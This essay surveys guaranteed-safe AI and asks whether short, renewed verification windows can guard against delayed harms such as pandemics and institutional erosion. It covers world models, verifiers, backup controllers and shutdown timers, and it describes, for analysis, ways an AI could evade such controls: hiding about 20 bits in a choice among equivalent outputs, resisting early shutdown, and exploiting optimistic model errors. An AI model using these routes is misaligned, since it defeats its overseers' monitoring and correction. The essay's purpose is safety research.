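# Whether guaranteed-safe AI can rely on short-horizon guarantees for long-horizon harms

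## Guaranteed-safe AI, verification horizons and delayed harm

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for making advanced AI systems safe by mathematical proof rather than by testing alone. The AI submits each output, such as a plan, program or control policy, to a checking procedure, and the output takes effect only if the procedure can show that its consequences stay within stated limits. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family and set out its common structure in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

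Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme that grew out of the same idea. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through verifying "gatekeepers". The current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, instead emphasises fleets of AI agents that model and verify critical computer-controlled systems.

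Any such proof covers a stretch of future time, called its verification horizon. For the neural-network controllers that engineers verify today, the horizon is typically seconds long. Some of the worst harms people fear from advanced AI would take years to appear. Delayed harm is harm that appears after the verification horizon of the action that caused or contributed to it. The dispute is over how much a short guarantee protects against delayed harm.

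### World model, specification and verifier

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind the car in front, is a convenient small example. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) verified a version in which a small neural network controls the following car's acceleration.

The world model is the mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. Here it is a few equations for the position, speed and acceleration of two cars, advanced in steps of a tenth of a second, with the lead car braking at a fixed setting. The safety specification is the formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. In this case, the gap must never fall below 10 metres plus 1.4 times the follower's speed, or 52 metres at 30 metres per second. The verifier is the procedure that proves or bounds how likely the system is to meet the specification. It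 takes all starting states in a given range, here with initial gaps between 79 and 100 metres, and computes, step by step, a region that must contain every state the cars could reach. If no part of that region breaks the gap rule in any of the 50 steps, the controller is safe for five seconds. The tool showed this in half a second.

Dalrymple and colleagues state the general scheme in the same three parts. Their world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because some uncertainty comes without known odds. Nobody can put a reliable probability on what a particular person will do, so the model lists possible behaviours and the verifier has to check them all. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a world model with a policy, meaning a rule that picks actions from past observations.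 The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. ("Safety" here has its broad everyday meaning, wider than the technical one in formal logic.)

Under the definition, the world model should also cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and the definition sets no limit on how far ahead those effects may be. Taken literally, this condition means that a specification that forbids contributing to a pandemic needs a world model that runs for as long as a pandemic takes to happen.

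The cruise-control proof shows that the gap holds for five seconds if the cars obey the model's equations and start within the given ranges, and the lead car brakes as assumed. It does not show that real cars obey those equations. The model leaves out ice, a third car cutting in, a lead driver who brakes harder than assumed, and anything that happens after five seconds. *SafeInferCom* (2026), which presents a method for checking robots' task plans, lists similar exclusions for its own guarantee: omissions in the model, failures of perception, and failures of physical execution. A proof addresses only verification, which engineers distinguish from validation. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that followed a conference of AI scientists, words the two questions as "did I build the system right?" (verification) and "did I build the right system?" (validation).

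Critics see the reliance on a world model as the central weakness of guaranteed-safe AI. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that the approach moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that this one at least makes them explicit. Both points seem right, and together they imply that a guarantee's value depends on how long its assumptions stay true. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a vehicle that passed its safety assessment under particular conditions has to keep checking that those conditions still hold.

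### Why a longer horizon is harder

Uncertainty about the world usually grows with time. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) models a lunar rover that navigates by camera in the dark. The possible error in the rover's position estimate grows by 10 centimetres in each direction for every second since it last switched on its headlights. That is half a metre after five seconds. By the same formula, it would be 360 metres after an hour, which is too large to say anything useful about avoiding rocks.

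A verifier has to allow for all of this spread. Computing the reachable states exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear systems with neural-network controllers, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one widely used tool. Verifiers therefore use a sound overapproximation, a model that covers everything that can happen and may also cover things that cannot. Ammann gives the example of a model that specifies only that the temperature is less than 50. A safety proof needs such a claim to be true, but not exact.

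Padding causes false alarms. If the padded region touches the forbidden one, the verifier returns "inconclusive", even if the real system would never go there. The padding also compounds, because each step of the calculation starts from the padded result of the previous step. Lin and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated rover driving at one metre per second near a single obstacle of one metre radius. They computed the region of starting states from which a collision could not be ruled out, in units that combine position and heading. With a horizon of half a second, this region measured 27 units using a tight method and 51 using a looser, popular tool. At two and a half seconds, the figures were 115 and 365. Part of that growth is real, since the rover has more time to hit something, and the rest is padding. The looser region was 1.9 times the size of the tighter one at the shortest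 horizon and 3.2 times at the longest, where the looser region equalled nearly 30% of the whole space under study.

More computation can reduce the padding. Akinwande and colleagues used twelve test problems with time windows of 1 to 40 seconds. One tool took 16,348 seconds (about four and a half hours) to certify a ten-second drive, while the fastest took 13 seconds, so better methods clearly help. But none of the six tools gave an answer for a quadrotor over a five-second window or for a spacecraft docking over a 40-second window. Better engineering is also unlikely to remove some worst cases. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that deciding exactly whether an agent is safe can be PSPACE-complete, even given the agent's full description. Computer scientists know no efficient general method for solving PSPACE-complete problems.

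So verification over a long horizon tends to fail, either because the model is too imprecise to show that anything is safe or because the calculation requires too much computation to finish. A thermostat is an exception. It can hold a room near its set temperature for a year about as reliably as for an hour, because it corrects each deviation as it arises. Ammann concedes that how far ahead anyone could verify an advanced AI is an open question. She expects the approach to suit domains with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids. One response is to verify a short window, then verify again before the next begins.

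### How model error accumulates

Even a flawless verifier inherits the errors of its world model. A footnote in Dalrymple and colleagues gives a simple formula for the effect. Suppose a policy provably meets the specification for n steps relative to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. Then the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

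(1 − e)^n

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − e. If it has been right so far, it is right at the next step with at least the same probability. Multiplying these probabilities over n steps gives a probability of at least (1 − e)^n that the model is right at every step, and the proof applies whenever it is.

Multiplying the per-step probabilities works only if e caps the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened yet. If e caps only the unconditional chance of an error at each step, the lower bound on the chance of no errors in n steps weakens to 1 − ne, which reaches zero after 1,000 steps when e is 0.001.

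With steps of one hour, the formula gives these minimum probabilities:

| Horizon | Steps | e = 0.001 | e = 0.0001 | e = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 24 | 97.6% | 99.8% | 99.998% |
| 30 days | 720 | 49% | 93% | 99.9% |
| One year | 8,760 | 0.02% | 42% | 99.1% |
| Ten years | 87,600 | practically 0 | 0.02% | 92% |

If errors are independent, a model that is right 999 hours in every 1,000 has about a 98% chance of running for a day without an error. That chance falls to about 50% over a month and almost zero over a year. Keeping it at 99% for a year would take an hourly error rate of about one in 870,000.

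These figures are lower bounds on the probability that the guarantee holds. A wrong model need not lead to harm, since it may be wrong about something that doesn't matter or wrong in the cautious direction. Errors can also cluster. For example, a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong from the start, and is otherwise always right, satisfies the assumption with e = 0.001, but its guarantee holds with probability at least 99.9% over any horizon. The 0.02% in the table therefore means that this argument gives almost no assurance against a violation within the year, not that a violation is 99.98% likely.

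A planning AI can raise e. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how such models fail, that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. An error rate measured in ordinary use may therefore be far too low for the plans an AI picks out of thousands because they look best in the model.

### A timeline for delayed harm

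Four moments matter in a delayed harm: the action, when the AI's output takes effect; the point of no return, after which no available response can prevent the harm; first detection, when somebody has evidence that something is wrong; and visible harm, when the damage occurs. The point of no return lies between the action and the visible harm. Detection can come at any time after the action, but it can help prevent the harm only if it comes before the point of no return.

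The verification horizon is a point on the same timeline, measured from the action. If it is set at 24 hours, the delayed visible harm falls after it, while the other two moments may fall before or after it.

Some delayed harm is slow but correctable. An AI that manages a city's wells might pump slightly more water than the rain replaces. No 24-hour check would detect a shortage, but the water table would drop a little each month. Anyone with a gauge could see the decline well before it became irreversible, and the city would have years to reduce pumping.

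Other harms become irreversible immediately. Suppose the AI approves stocking a river with a fast-breeding foreign fish that nobody can remove. Once the fish are released that afternoon, the harm can't be undone, though the native species may take ten years to disappear. The 24-hour window therefore includes the irreversible step but none of the resulting damage.

Harm can also be the sum of many small contributions. Suppose a lake can absorb 10,000 kilograms of a pollutant before its fish die, and a million separately approved discharges add 10 grams each. Each discharge looks harmless when the verifier checks it alone. The point of no return depends on the total, and it may be impossible to attribute it to any one action. This pattern can overlap with the others, since the total may or may not be easy to reduce.

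### Two running examples

An AI contributes to a pandemic if it gives help that later plays a part in making or releasing a dangerous pathogen. The AI's output takes effect in a moment, but the harm comes months or years later and depends on the choices of people the AI may never deal with. Nobody can recall information once it is out, but the pandemic itself reaches the point of no return later, because someone may still intercept the work. It reaches that point at the latest when transmission outruns every available means of containment, which may happen before the first unusual cases reach a doctor. The closest example in Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI that screens requests for synthetic DNA and must show that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. The world model they sketch for it relates molecular structure to disease but does not cover what a customer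 does with the product the following year.

Institutional erosion is the slow weakening of the bodies through which a society notices and corrects its mistakes, such as courts, elections, regulators and the press. AI might contribute by producing millions of misleading articles, or by making routine decisions for officials until they lose the ability to make them. Dalrymple and colleagues list disinformation and the centralisation of economic or political power among the risks of AI, and they accept that nobody can model social phenomena as rigorously as a sensor. Ammann likewise thinks the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Even the specification is hard to write, because erosion has no agreed measure comparable to a pandemic's infections and deaths, and historians may disagree decades later about when the point of no return passed. Unlike the pollution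 of the lake, erosion also brings the point of no return nearer as it proceeds, because a weaker press and weaker courts are worse at noticing and reversing the decline.

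## The case for verifying short windows and renewing them

It may be possible to verify an AI's effects over a day, and then over the next day, even if nobody can verify them over a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that operators could deploy guaranteed-safe AI for a fixed window at a time. If the system has not passed verification again by the end of the window, it shuts down or moves to a safe mode. Each proof then covers less time, which makes it easier to produce and more reliable.

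Under this rule the system stops by default. If the next window is too hard to verify, the operators go without the AI rather than run it unverified. Stopping has to be safe for this to work, and sometimes it isn't. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, nobody can simply disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. Such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

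A renewal also lets the verifier start again from what has actually happened. For example, if the lunar rover switches on its headlights every five seconds, its position error never exceeds half a metre, however long it drives. World models can also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the conditions an AI meets to shift over time, partly because powerful AI will create new situations. They raise this as a limit of testing, but it is also a reason to revise a world model often.

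Renewing a guarantee without new information adds little. Thirty consecutive one-day guarantees multiply to the same bound as a single 30-day proof. The bound improves only if somebody uses the renewals to find and correct errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest adding a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the world model during operation and raises an alarm when they disagree.

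### Staying within reach of a backup

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed-safe AI, has argued that guarantees about the physical world would cover short periods at best. Nora Ammann addresses this objection in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. She leaves open how far ahead verification can reach, but she thinks the approach would lose little of its usefulness if only short guarantees were possible. Her main reason is that the verifier can check something easier than whether the AI will always keep the system safe.

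Her example is the black-box simplex architecture, which has two controllers. The advanced controller is the capable AI, and the baseline controller is simpler and more conservative. The verifier checks only that the system stays in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the baseline controller could still bring it back to a safe course.

Suppose an AI is driving a train towards a red signal at its top speed of 30 metres per second. The baseline controller only brakes, and it can stop the train in 450 metres, so the train is recoverable as long as it is at least 450 metres from the signal. Once a second, the verifier checks two seconds ahead. When the train is 520 metres away, two more seconds would bring it to 460 metres, so the AI keeps control. A second later the train is at 490 metres, and two more seconds would bring it to 430, which is too close. The AI keeps control for the one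 second left in the window already verified, then the baseline controller brakes at 460 metres and stops the train 10 metres short of the signal.

The verifier checked only the next two seconds, although a train braking at this rate takes 30 seconds to stop. Two seconds was enough because somebody had already worked out that the train can stop within 450 metres. The design still needs a proof about the longer period, but that proof concerns a simple, fixed controller, which is much easier to analyse than an advanced AI. Under suitable conditions, each successful check leaves the system recoverable at the next one, so short checks can protect it for as long as they continue.

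Ammann adds that this design makes the safety specification easier to write, because designers don't have to define safety in full. They would still have to specify which states the backup should return to, and they would need a backup that works. Many of the activities people might hand over to AI have no existing backup comparable to a train's brakes.

In the comments, Zac Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible "risible" and asked for a demonstration project. He also thought runtime monitoring was an excellent idea, but one that would be pointless if anyone believed there was a guarantee. His request for a demonstration is fair. His point about monitoring seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring tests whether it is.

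A highly intelligent AI could also hide something harmful in an output that passes the check. For example, an AI that may choose among a million equally good timetables can encode about 20 bits of information in its choice. Ammann would require a proof that the approved solution is the only one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, she would accept a limit on how much information the choice can convey. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would fit such a rule. The fraction is probably small, since most useful plans have many acceptable alternatives.

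### How long a window should be

Ammann describes a trade-off in which a shorter window makes each proof easier but leaves less time to produce the next one. Suppose the verifier checks tomorrow's plan while the AI carries out today's. The AI can then work without interruption only if each check takes no more than a day.

In the driving problems that Akinwande and colleagues used, verifying five seconds of cruise control took well under five seconds, but no tool certified the ten-second drive in under ten seconds. Each proof covers a range of starting states, so an engineer could reuse it as long as the controller stays the same and the car stays within that range. But an AI that keeps producing new plans would require new verification each time.

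Some of the work of each renewal stays the same however short the window is. Somebody has to measure the current state of the world, and if people must approve the renewal, they need time to read and discuss the evidence. A committee that takes two days to decide can't renew a one-day window without leaving the AI idle. Ammann says the right balance depends on context. Chemical plants and power grids need corrections within minutes or less, so people could not approve each one. A research programme could wait for a weekly meeting.

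AI may make proofs much faster to produce. Ammann's profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, describes her work at ARIA as building tools that let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified software and control systems "at unprecedented speed and scale". In an interview published by ARIA (2025), David Dalrymple gave the same trend as one reason for dropping a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team, since he expected many of the capabilities it would have developed to arrive soon anyway. Faster proofs would allow shorter windows where proof is the slowest step, but they wouldn't reduce the time a committee needs for its review.

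### The shutdown timer

A finite window limits what the proof covers, but not what the AI is trying to achieve. An AI with long-term aims might treat each renewal as an obstacle to get past. Dalrymple therefore proposed limiting the AI's objective in time as well, using a shutdown timer and a reward function that doesn't depend on anything that happens after the timer expires.

The designer gives the AI its ordinary reward until the deadline, followed by a large penalty if it is still running. Take a robot that folds laundry for ten minutes and can earn between 0 and 1 point a minute, or at most 10 points in total. The designer sets the penalty at C times this maximum. In general, if the time limit is T and the reward per unit of time lies between a and b, the penalty is

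C × T × (b − a)

An AI that maximises its expected reward will then shut down on time with probability at least 1 − 1/C. With C at 100, the laundry robot faces a penalty of 1,000 points and will shut down on time with probability at least 99%. If its chance of overrunning were higher than 1%, it would expect to lose more than 10 points to the penalty. It can't earn more than 10, so its expected total would be below zero. It could do better by folding nothing and shutting down on time, which scores at least zero.

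The proof assumes that some policy is certain to shut down in time and that the AI maximises this reward. Real machines can't meet the first assumption exactly, since any component can fail. The second assumption is a more serious difficulty, because training might produce a network that pursues some other goal in unfamiliar situations and ignores the deadline. Davidad relies on formal verification to rule this out, so the timer can't replace the verifier.

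A timer is easier to design than an off switch. An AI that expects someone to switch it off may have a reason to prevent or provoke that, depending on how the designer scores being switched off. A timer runs out whatever the AI does, so the AI has nothing to gain by influencing anyone's decision about the timer. It may still resist people who try to switch it off early.

The timer is attractive mainly because a short-lived AI has less use for power. If an AI can go on earning reward forever, even a tiny chance of shutdown puts an enormous total at risk, and the AI may gain by spending years taking control of the world to remove that chance. If taking over the world takes at least a day, a laundry robot with ten minutes to run gains nothing by starting. But it might still secure itself against interruption if it could do so in two minutes. That would use a fifth of its working time, which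 is worthwhile if it thinks an early shutdown is more than 20% likely. People or other AIs with longer-term aims might also reward it now for help that benefits them later. The timer removes a motive for long-term schemes, but it gives the AI no reason to care about the state in which it leaves the world.

Expiry also gives people regular chances to change course. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, notes that people can restart everything if they dislike the outcome when time runs out. They could correct the world model, rewrite the specification or train a different AI.

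Renewing short guarantees makes an imperfect specification more tolerable. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple is optimistic about finding specifications that ensure safety for a few weeks, until somebody finds a better solution. He compares the task to protecting someone's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, which requires no understanding of music. Kolly and Segerie are less comfortable with relying on a partial solution for decades. People also know which sound levels are safe only because others have studied how hearing responds to years of noise, and nobody has a similar record yet for many effects of advanced AI.

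The third reason is protection against lock-in, where an early choice fixes the course of events for a long time. If people give an AI the wrong objective, it pursues that objective only until its time limit expires. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Davidad wrote that he was "pretty confident" that time limits could make high-performing AI avoid lock-in. He then imagined that the most senior AI might run for "some number of decades", long enough for researchers to find a fuller solution to alignment. In a later comment, he gave its time limit as a matter of days. A window of days is far easier to verify, but it ends before almost all delayed harms would appear, whereas a window of decades would include most of them, if anyone could verify it.

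### Time limits at two levels

The Open Agency Architecture is Dalrymple's early plan for combining these ideas, and he has since replaced most of it with the Safeguarded AI programme. The name comes from Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which contrasts single AI agents with agencies, where AI models fill separate roles like people in an organisation. An agent with open-ended goals may have a motive to secretly plan to gain power, whereas an agency works on bounded tasks with limited time and budgets.

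In Dalrymple's version, a top-level AI plans in broad terms and hands out specific jobs, such as writing a program or moving a robot arm, to narrower AIs. The top-level AI runs for a matter of days before human operators decide whether to redeploy it. The narrower AIs have much tighter limits, and the top-level AI decides whether to redeploy them. Kolly and Segerie suggest a week for the top level and a minute for the narrower AIs. At those settings, a single continuous job would involve 10,080 renewals for every human decision.

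In addition to time limits, Kolly and Segerie describe limits that confine a narrow AI to one part of its environment or one level of abstraction, and some decisions would need several AIs to agree, much as aircraft use triple redundancy. These limits matter for delayed harm because they restrict how much an AI can set in motion before its time runs out. An AI that can adjust one valve for a minute has fewer ways to cause harm next year than one that can send emails for a minute.

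In addition to a proof, the plan includes a review process that shows stakeholders the likely results of deploying the proposed policy and of carrying on without it. They then decide collectively whether to deploy it. Dalrymple put the probability that the plan would work in time at about 30%, and described it as a research agenda that humanity doesn't yet entirely know how to engineer. He also argued that failure would be fairly harmless, because an AI whose safety nobody can prove would never be released from containment.

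### Where its supporters expect it to work

Ammann confines her claims to well-understood domains without much chaos, in which she includes electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development. The approach fits poorly with problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out. A grid operator, for example, can forecast the demand of a million households quite well without knowing when any one of them will boil a kettle. Ammann doesn't consider the approach a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

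Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates stick to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI when they argue that it is important. Ammann answers that many narrow applications can add up. Verified software and better-protected power and water systems would reduce the damage that hostile people or AIs could do, even if no proof covered those attackers' plans. ARIA has since turned its programme towards cybersecurity, where the approach is most practical. This is a reasonable case for funding the work, but it supports a more modest claim than the 2024 paper's definition, which requires a model of all relevant future effects.

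The concession leaves part of the pandemic problem tractable. Dalrymple thought that specifications protecting the boundaries of the human body could cover deaths from violence and pandemics, though not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. Ammann says more concretely that we can show a virus can't infect people by checking every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells and showing that none lets the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that her wider plan for screening DNA and preparing antibodies is too hard for current technology.

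Such a test is attractive because it avoids the long horizon altogether. The verifier checks what a molecule can do now, so it doesn't have to predict what a customer will do next year. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, suggests a simpler version in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the DNA sequences it considers safe, and the synthesis machine would provably make nothing else. Checking a sequence against the list is quick because the board has already made the difficult judgement about long-term consequences.

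Both proposals apply controls when a machine makes something. They don't cover an AI that explains a laboratory technique to someone who then uses equipment without these controls. Whether that explanation contributes to a pandemic depends on what one person decides to do with it. The explanation would also probably be given in a conversation, which Ammann also excludes.

The concession leaves a much weaker case where the harm is institutional erosion. Some of the behaviour involved, such as how many people read a newspaper, may average out, but nobody has a well-tested theory of how such changes weaken a court or an election. To defend against deliberate manipulation, Davidad would build few assumptions about human behaviour into the world model and penalise plans that push the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. If the verifier has to allow for almost any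 human reaction, the surest way to keep a plan's penalty low is to leave people alone. He acknowledges that somebody could misuse the system by removing this protection and adding a detailed model of how human brains respond to language.

Erosion can also happen without manipulation, as officials come to rely on an AI whose every decision meets its specification. The AI would come up for renewal every few days, but the officials deciding would be less and less able to judge its work or do without it.

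## The case that delayed harms escape short guarantees

Renewing a guarantee daily can prevent a harm only if a renewal comes before the harm becomes unavoidable and somebody can tell by then that it is coming. The objection to short guarantees is that the worst harms may meet neither condition.

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson predicted that nobody would soon obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best, he wrote, there might be guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour, "over short periods of time". Ammann took this to mean that the guarantees would be too short to be useful, in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. But Dickson says little about time itself. Most of his essay is about how hard it is to model the world, and short horizons are one consequence of that difficulty.

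One of Dickson's examples is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that its onboard software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the descent would succeed, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. A Mars landing takes minutes and obeys well-understood physics, so it ought to be a fairly easy case, much easier than an AI's influence on a society over ten years.

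### How far ahead models reach

Dickson argues that to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the whole body together over a number of years. He contrasts this with one of the most advanced cell simulations of its day, in which researchers at the University of Illinois in 2022 simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of two billion atoms. They kept the work manageable by choosing a minimal cell, a bacterium with almost no genes beyond those it needs to live. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated than that.

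Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, have since simulated the same kind of cell through its complete cycle of about 100 minutes, including growth and division. According to QCB, the research centre behind the model, it tracks every essential molecule in the cell. The simulated period is five times as long as in the 2022 run, but only about 1/5,000 of a year. At a fivefold gain every four years, simulations of this one bacterium would reach a full year in about two decades. Two data points can't support a forecast, and AI may speed the work up. Even so, simulating a whole body over several years is so much harder that faster simulation alone seems unlikely to achieve it soon.

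The comparison is somewhat unfair to guaranteed-safe AI, because a verifier may not need a simulation. Ammann's test of whether a virus can enter human cells does not depend on anything that happens afterwards. Steve Omohundro made the general point in reply to Dickson. We know without simulating it that a weight bouncing on an ideal spring keeps the same total energy, which limits how far it can swing at any future time. Another commenter doubted that complex cognitive systems would allow such simplifications, and nobody has found a comparable law for how a population responds to an epidemic.

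In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software testing tool Hypothesis, adds that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. He says he isn't against formal verification, but he objects to a proposal by Max Tegmark and Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines that verify the safety of what they make. He thinks this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He says the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown, and that biologists only recently found that some RNA in the gut assembles itself into rectangles, for reasons they don't understand. Omohundro replied that he had meant a machine that makes only what is on an approved list, which requires much less knowledge of biology.

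Gaps in knowledge are worse for long guarantees than for short ones because an unforeseen mechanism has more time to act over a long horizon. A sound overapproximation can allow for an unmeasured quantity if somebody knows that it matters. It can't allow for an unforeseen mechanism unless it permits almost any outcome, and then the verifier will reject nearly every plan.

Measuring the starting state poses a similar difficulty. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a piece of human brain about one-millionth the size of the whole, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon have the starting data for a detailed simulation of a person. Ammann answers that a guarantee that only bounds a variable doesn't need complete starting data. That is true of stable systems, but in chaotic ones small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, measuring the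 starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten days.

Misinformation may be a harder problem than biology. Dickson considers whether a chatbot's answer could spread it. The designer can't know in advance whether the user will post the answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, and so doesn't know whose mind to model. Even a true answer might mislead people when someone repeats it out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this, noting that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend in complicated ways on many facts about the world.

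Software has the same problem. A commenter who supports shipping programs with proofs attached asked how anyone would prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Each message the program sends might be ordinary, so the proof would have to cover the code of every system the program might contact, including bugs nobody has found yet.

### What the definition requires

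Short windows also fit poorly with the 2024 definition, which requires a model of all relevant future effects. A window can limit how long the AI acts or how far ahead the verifier checks. Limiting how long the AI acts doesn't shorten the effects of its actions. Dalrymple and colleagues' claim that finite deployment makes verification easier seems to depend on both limits.

One proposed use of guaranteed-safe AI is a "climate agent" that designs geoengineering schemes which verifiably stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems. The AI might finish a design in an afternoon, but the results would take decades to appear. A proof that nothing goes wrong in the first 24 hours after an aircraft releases reflective particles would miss almost all the effects people would want to know about.

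The definition does allow a short-horizon model, because it covers only effects relevant to the specification. If the specification is only about today, anything that happens after midnight is irrelevant. A one-day model is therefore enough to check "no pandemic begins today", but not "nothing released today leads to a pandemic". The first specification is easier to prove largely because it leaves out pandemics that begin later, which are the harm people are worried about.

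Agustin Martinez Suñe objected that Dickson had exaggerated what the approach promises, since a specification can include probabilities of harm and doesn't require a failure rate of 0%. This is a fair correction, and it means a verifier could estimate the probability of harm over a long period. That probability may still be worryingly high, since a 1% chance of catastrophe each year compounds to about 40% over 50 years.

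Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve AI that can carry out complicated plans very reliably, and infer that a world in which such plans succeed is predictable enough for an adequate model. This argument has some force for harms that an AI plans, but less for harms that nobody plans, such as the decline of a court whose judges have come to rely on an AI's drafts. Planning is also easier than verifying, because a planner needs only one route that works and can correct its course on the way, while a verifier has to show that none of the ways a plan might unfold leads to disaster.

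Users can get around a time limit by stringing short runs together. Hatfield-Dodds points out that anyone with access to an AI tool can turn it into an agent with a trivial loop that asks for the best next action, has a robot carry it out, and repeats. Each run might satisfy a one-minute guarantee while the robot pursues the same project for a year.

### Forever or for a while

In 2023, Dalrymple published a list of well-known problems in AI safety and his plan's answer to each. Because human values are hard to specify, he proposed specifying only that no catastrophe occurs, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water. This would give people time to work on the harder problem of what they want AI to achieve.

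One reader asked whether Dalrymple wanted the absence of catastrophe to last forever or only for a fixed time, such as ten years. If it has to last forever, the AI must judge very distant futures. The reader imagined one in which self-copying robots take everything on Earth apart and turn it into computers, while recording how the world used to be and feeding those records into a complicated calculation. This might be a good outcome if the calculation amounts to people living happily as software, but otherwise everyone is dead. An AI that forbids all such futures could prevent very good ones, while one that allows them could let through terrible ones.

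A fixed period avoids that judgement, but an unfriendly AI could wait for the period to end. As a possible fix, the reader suggested that the protective AI block every other powerful AI that lacks cryptographically signed approval from human experts. They thought this would be tricky but perhaps doable.

Dalrymple's stated aim of buying time commits him to something closer to the fixed period. This is the more practical choice, but an end date is a problem even if no hostile AI is waiting for it. A pathogen that spreads unnoticed for ten years and kills in the eleventh would satisfy a ten-year specification. Operators could extend the specification every year so that it always covers the next ten years, which would catch some slow harms. But each renewal would require a ten-year prediction, which short windows were supposed to avoid.

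### Knock-on effects and influence

In a second exchange under the same list, a reader described a catastrophe in which AI-driven propaganda leaves everyone effectively insane, and asked how a verifier could recognise it without a full account of human values or of good reasoning. Dalrymple answered that his plan's penalty for changing the world's course should steer an AI away from propaganda. The follow-up question was how to define such a change. Any AI that accomplishes something has to take actions with butterfly effects, meaning small changes that eventually make a large difference. The system must allow those actions but still exclude attempts to influence people.

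Dalrymple's own example of clean water shows the problem. Suppose an AI designs new pipes for a town, and every household saves an hour a day. People spend the hour differently, some meet partners they would otherwise never have met, and 20 years later the town has different children, businesses and councillors. If the penalty counts all these changes, the AI can't lay the pipes. But a penalty that ignores changes that start out so small may also ignore a slight slant in the news those households read, which could change the council just as much. A shorter horizon doesn't help distinguish the two effects, because both look negligible after one day.

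Another reader suggested scoring each plan in a version of the model where selected variables, such as how people vote, stay at the values they would have had anyway. The AI then gains nothing by changing votes. But its plan could still change votes by accident, and the designers would have to know in advance which variables to protect.

### The argument as five premises

With the steps that critics leave unstated filled in, the objection has five premises:

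1. Some catastrophic harms appear later than any horizon a verifier can handle.
2. Checking that a state is recoverable requires the same long prediction as checking for the harm itself.
3. Observable precursors, which a verifier can check in place of a later harm, miss some of the routes to it.
4. An AI that optimises under a deadline favours plans whose costs fall after the deadline.
5. People may notice the harm only after its point of no return.

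If all five premises are true, an AI could pass every check and still contribute to a catastrophe. Recoverability, precursors and human vigilance can each protect people from harms that appear after the horizon, so the objection holds only if all three can fail. Where one of them works reliably, as recoverability does for a braking train, short guarantees may be enough. The premise about optimisation affects how often harms would get past the checks, but it isn't needed to show that they could.

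Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds mostly argue that the world is too complex and too poorly understood to model over long periods. They make this case well for pandemics and politics. But their evidence mostly concerns detailed simulation, and a cruder model might predict further ahead, so it doesn't show that harms will appear after even the longest tractable horizon.

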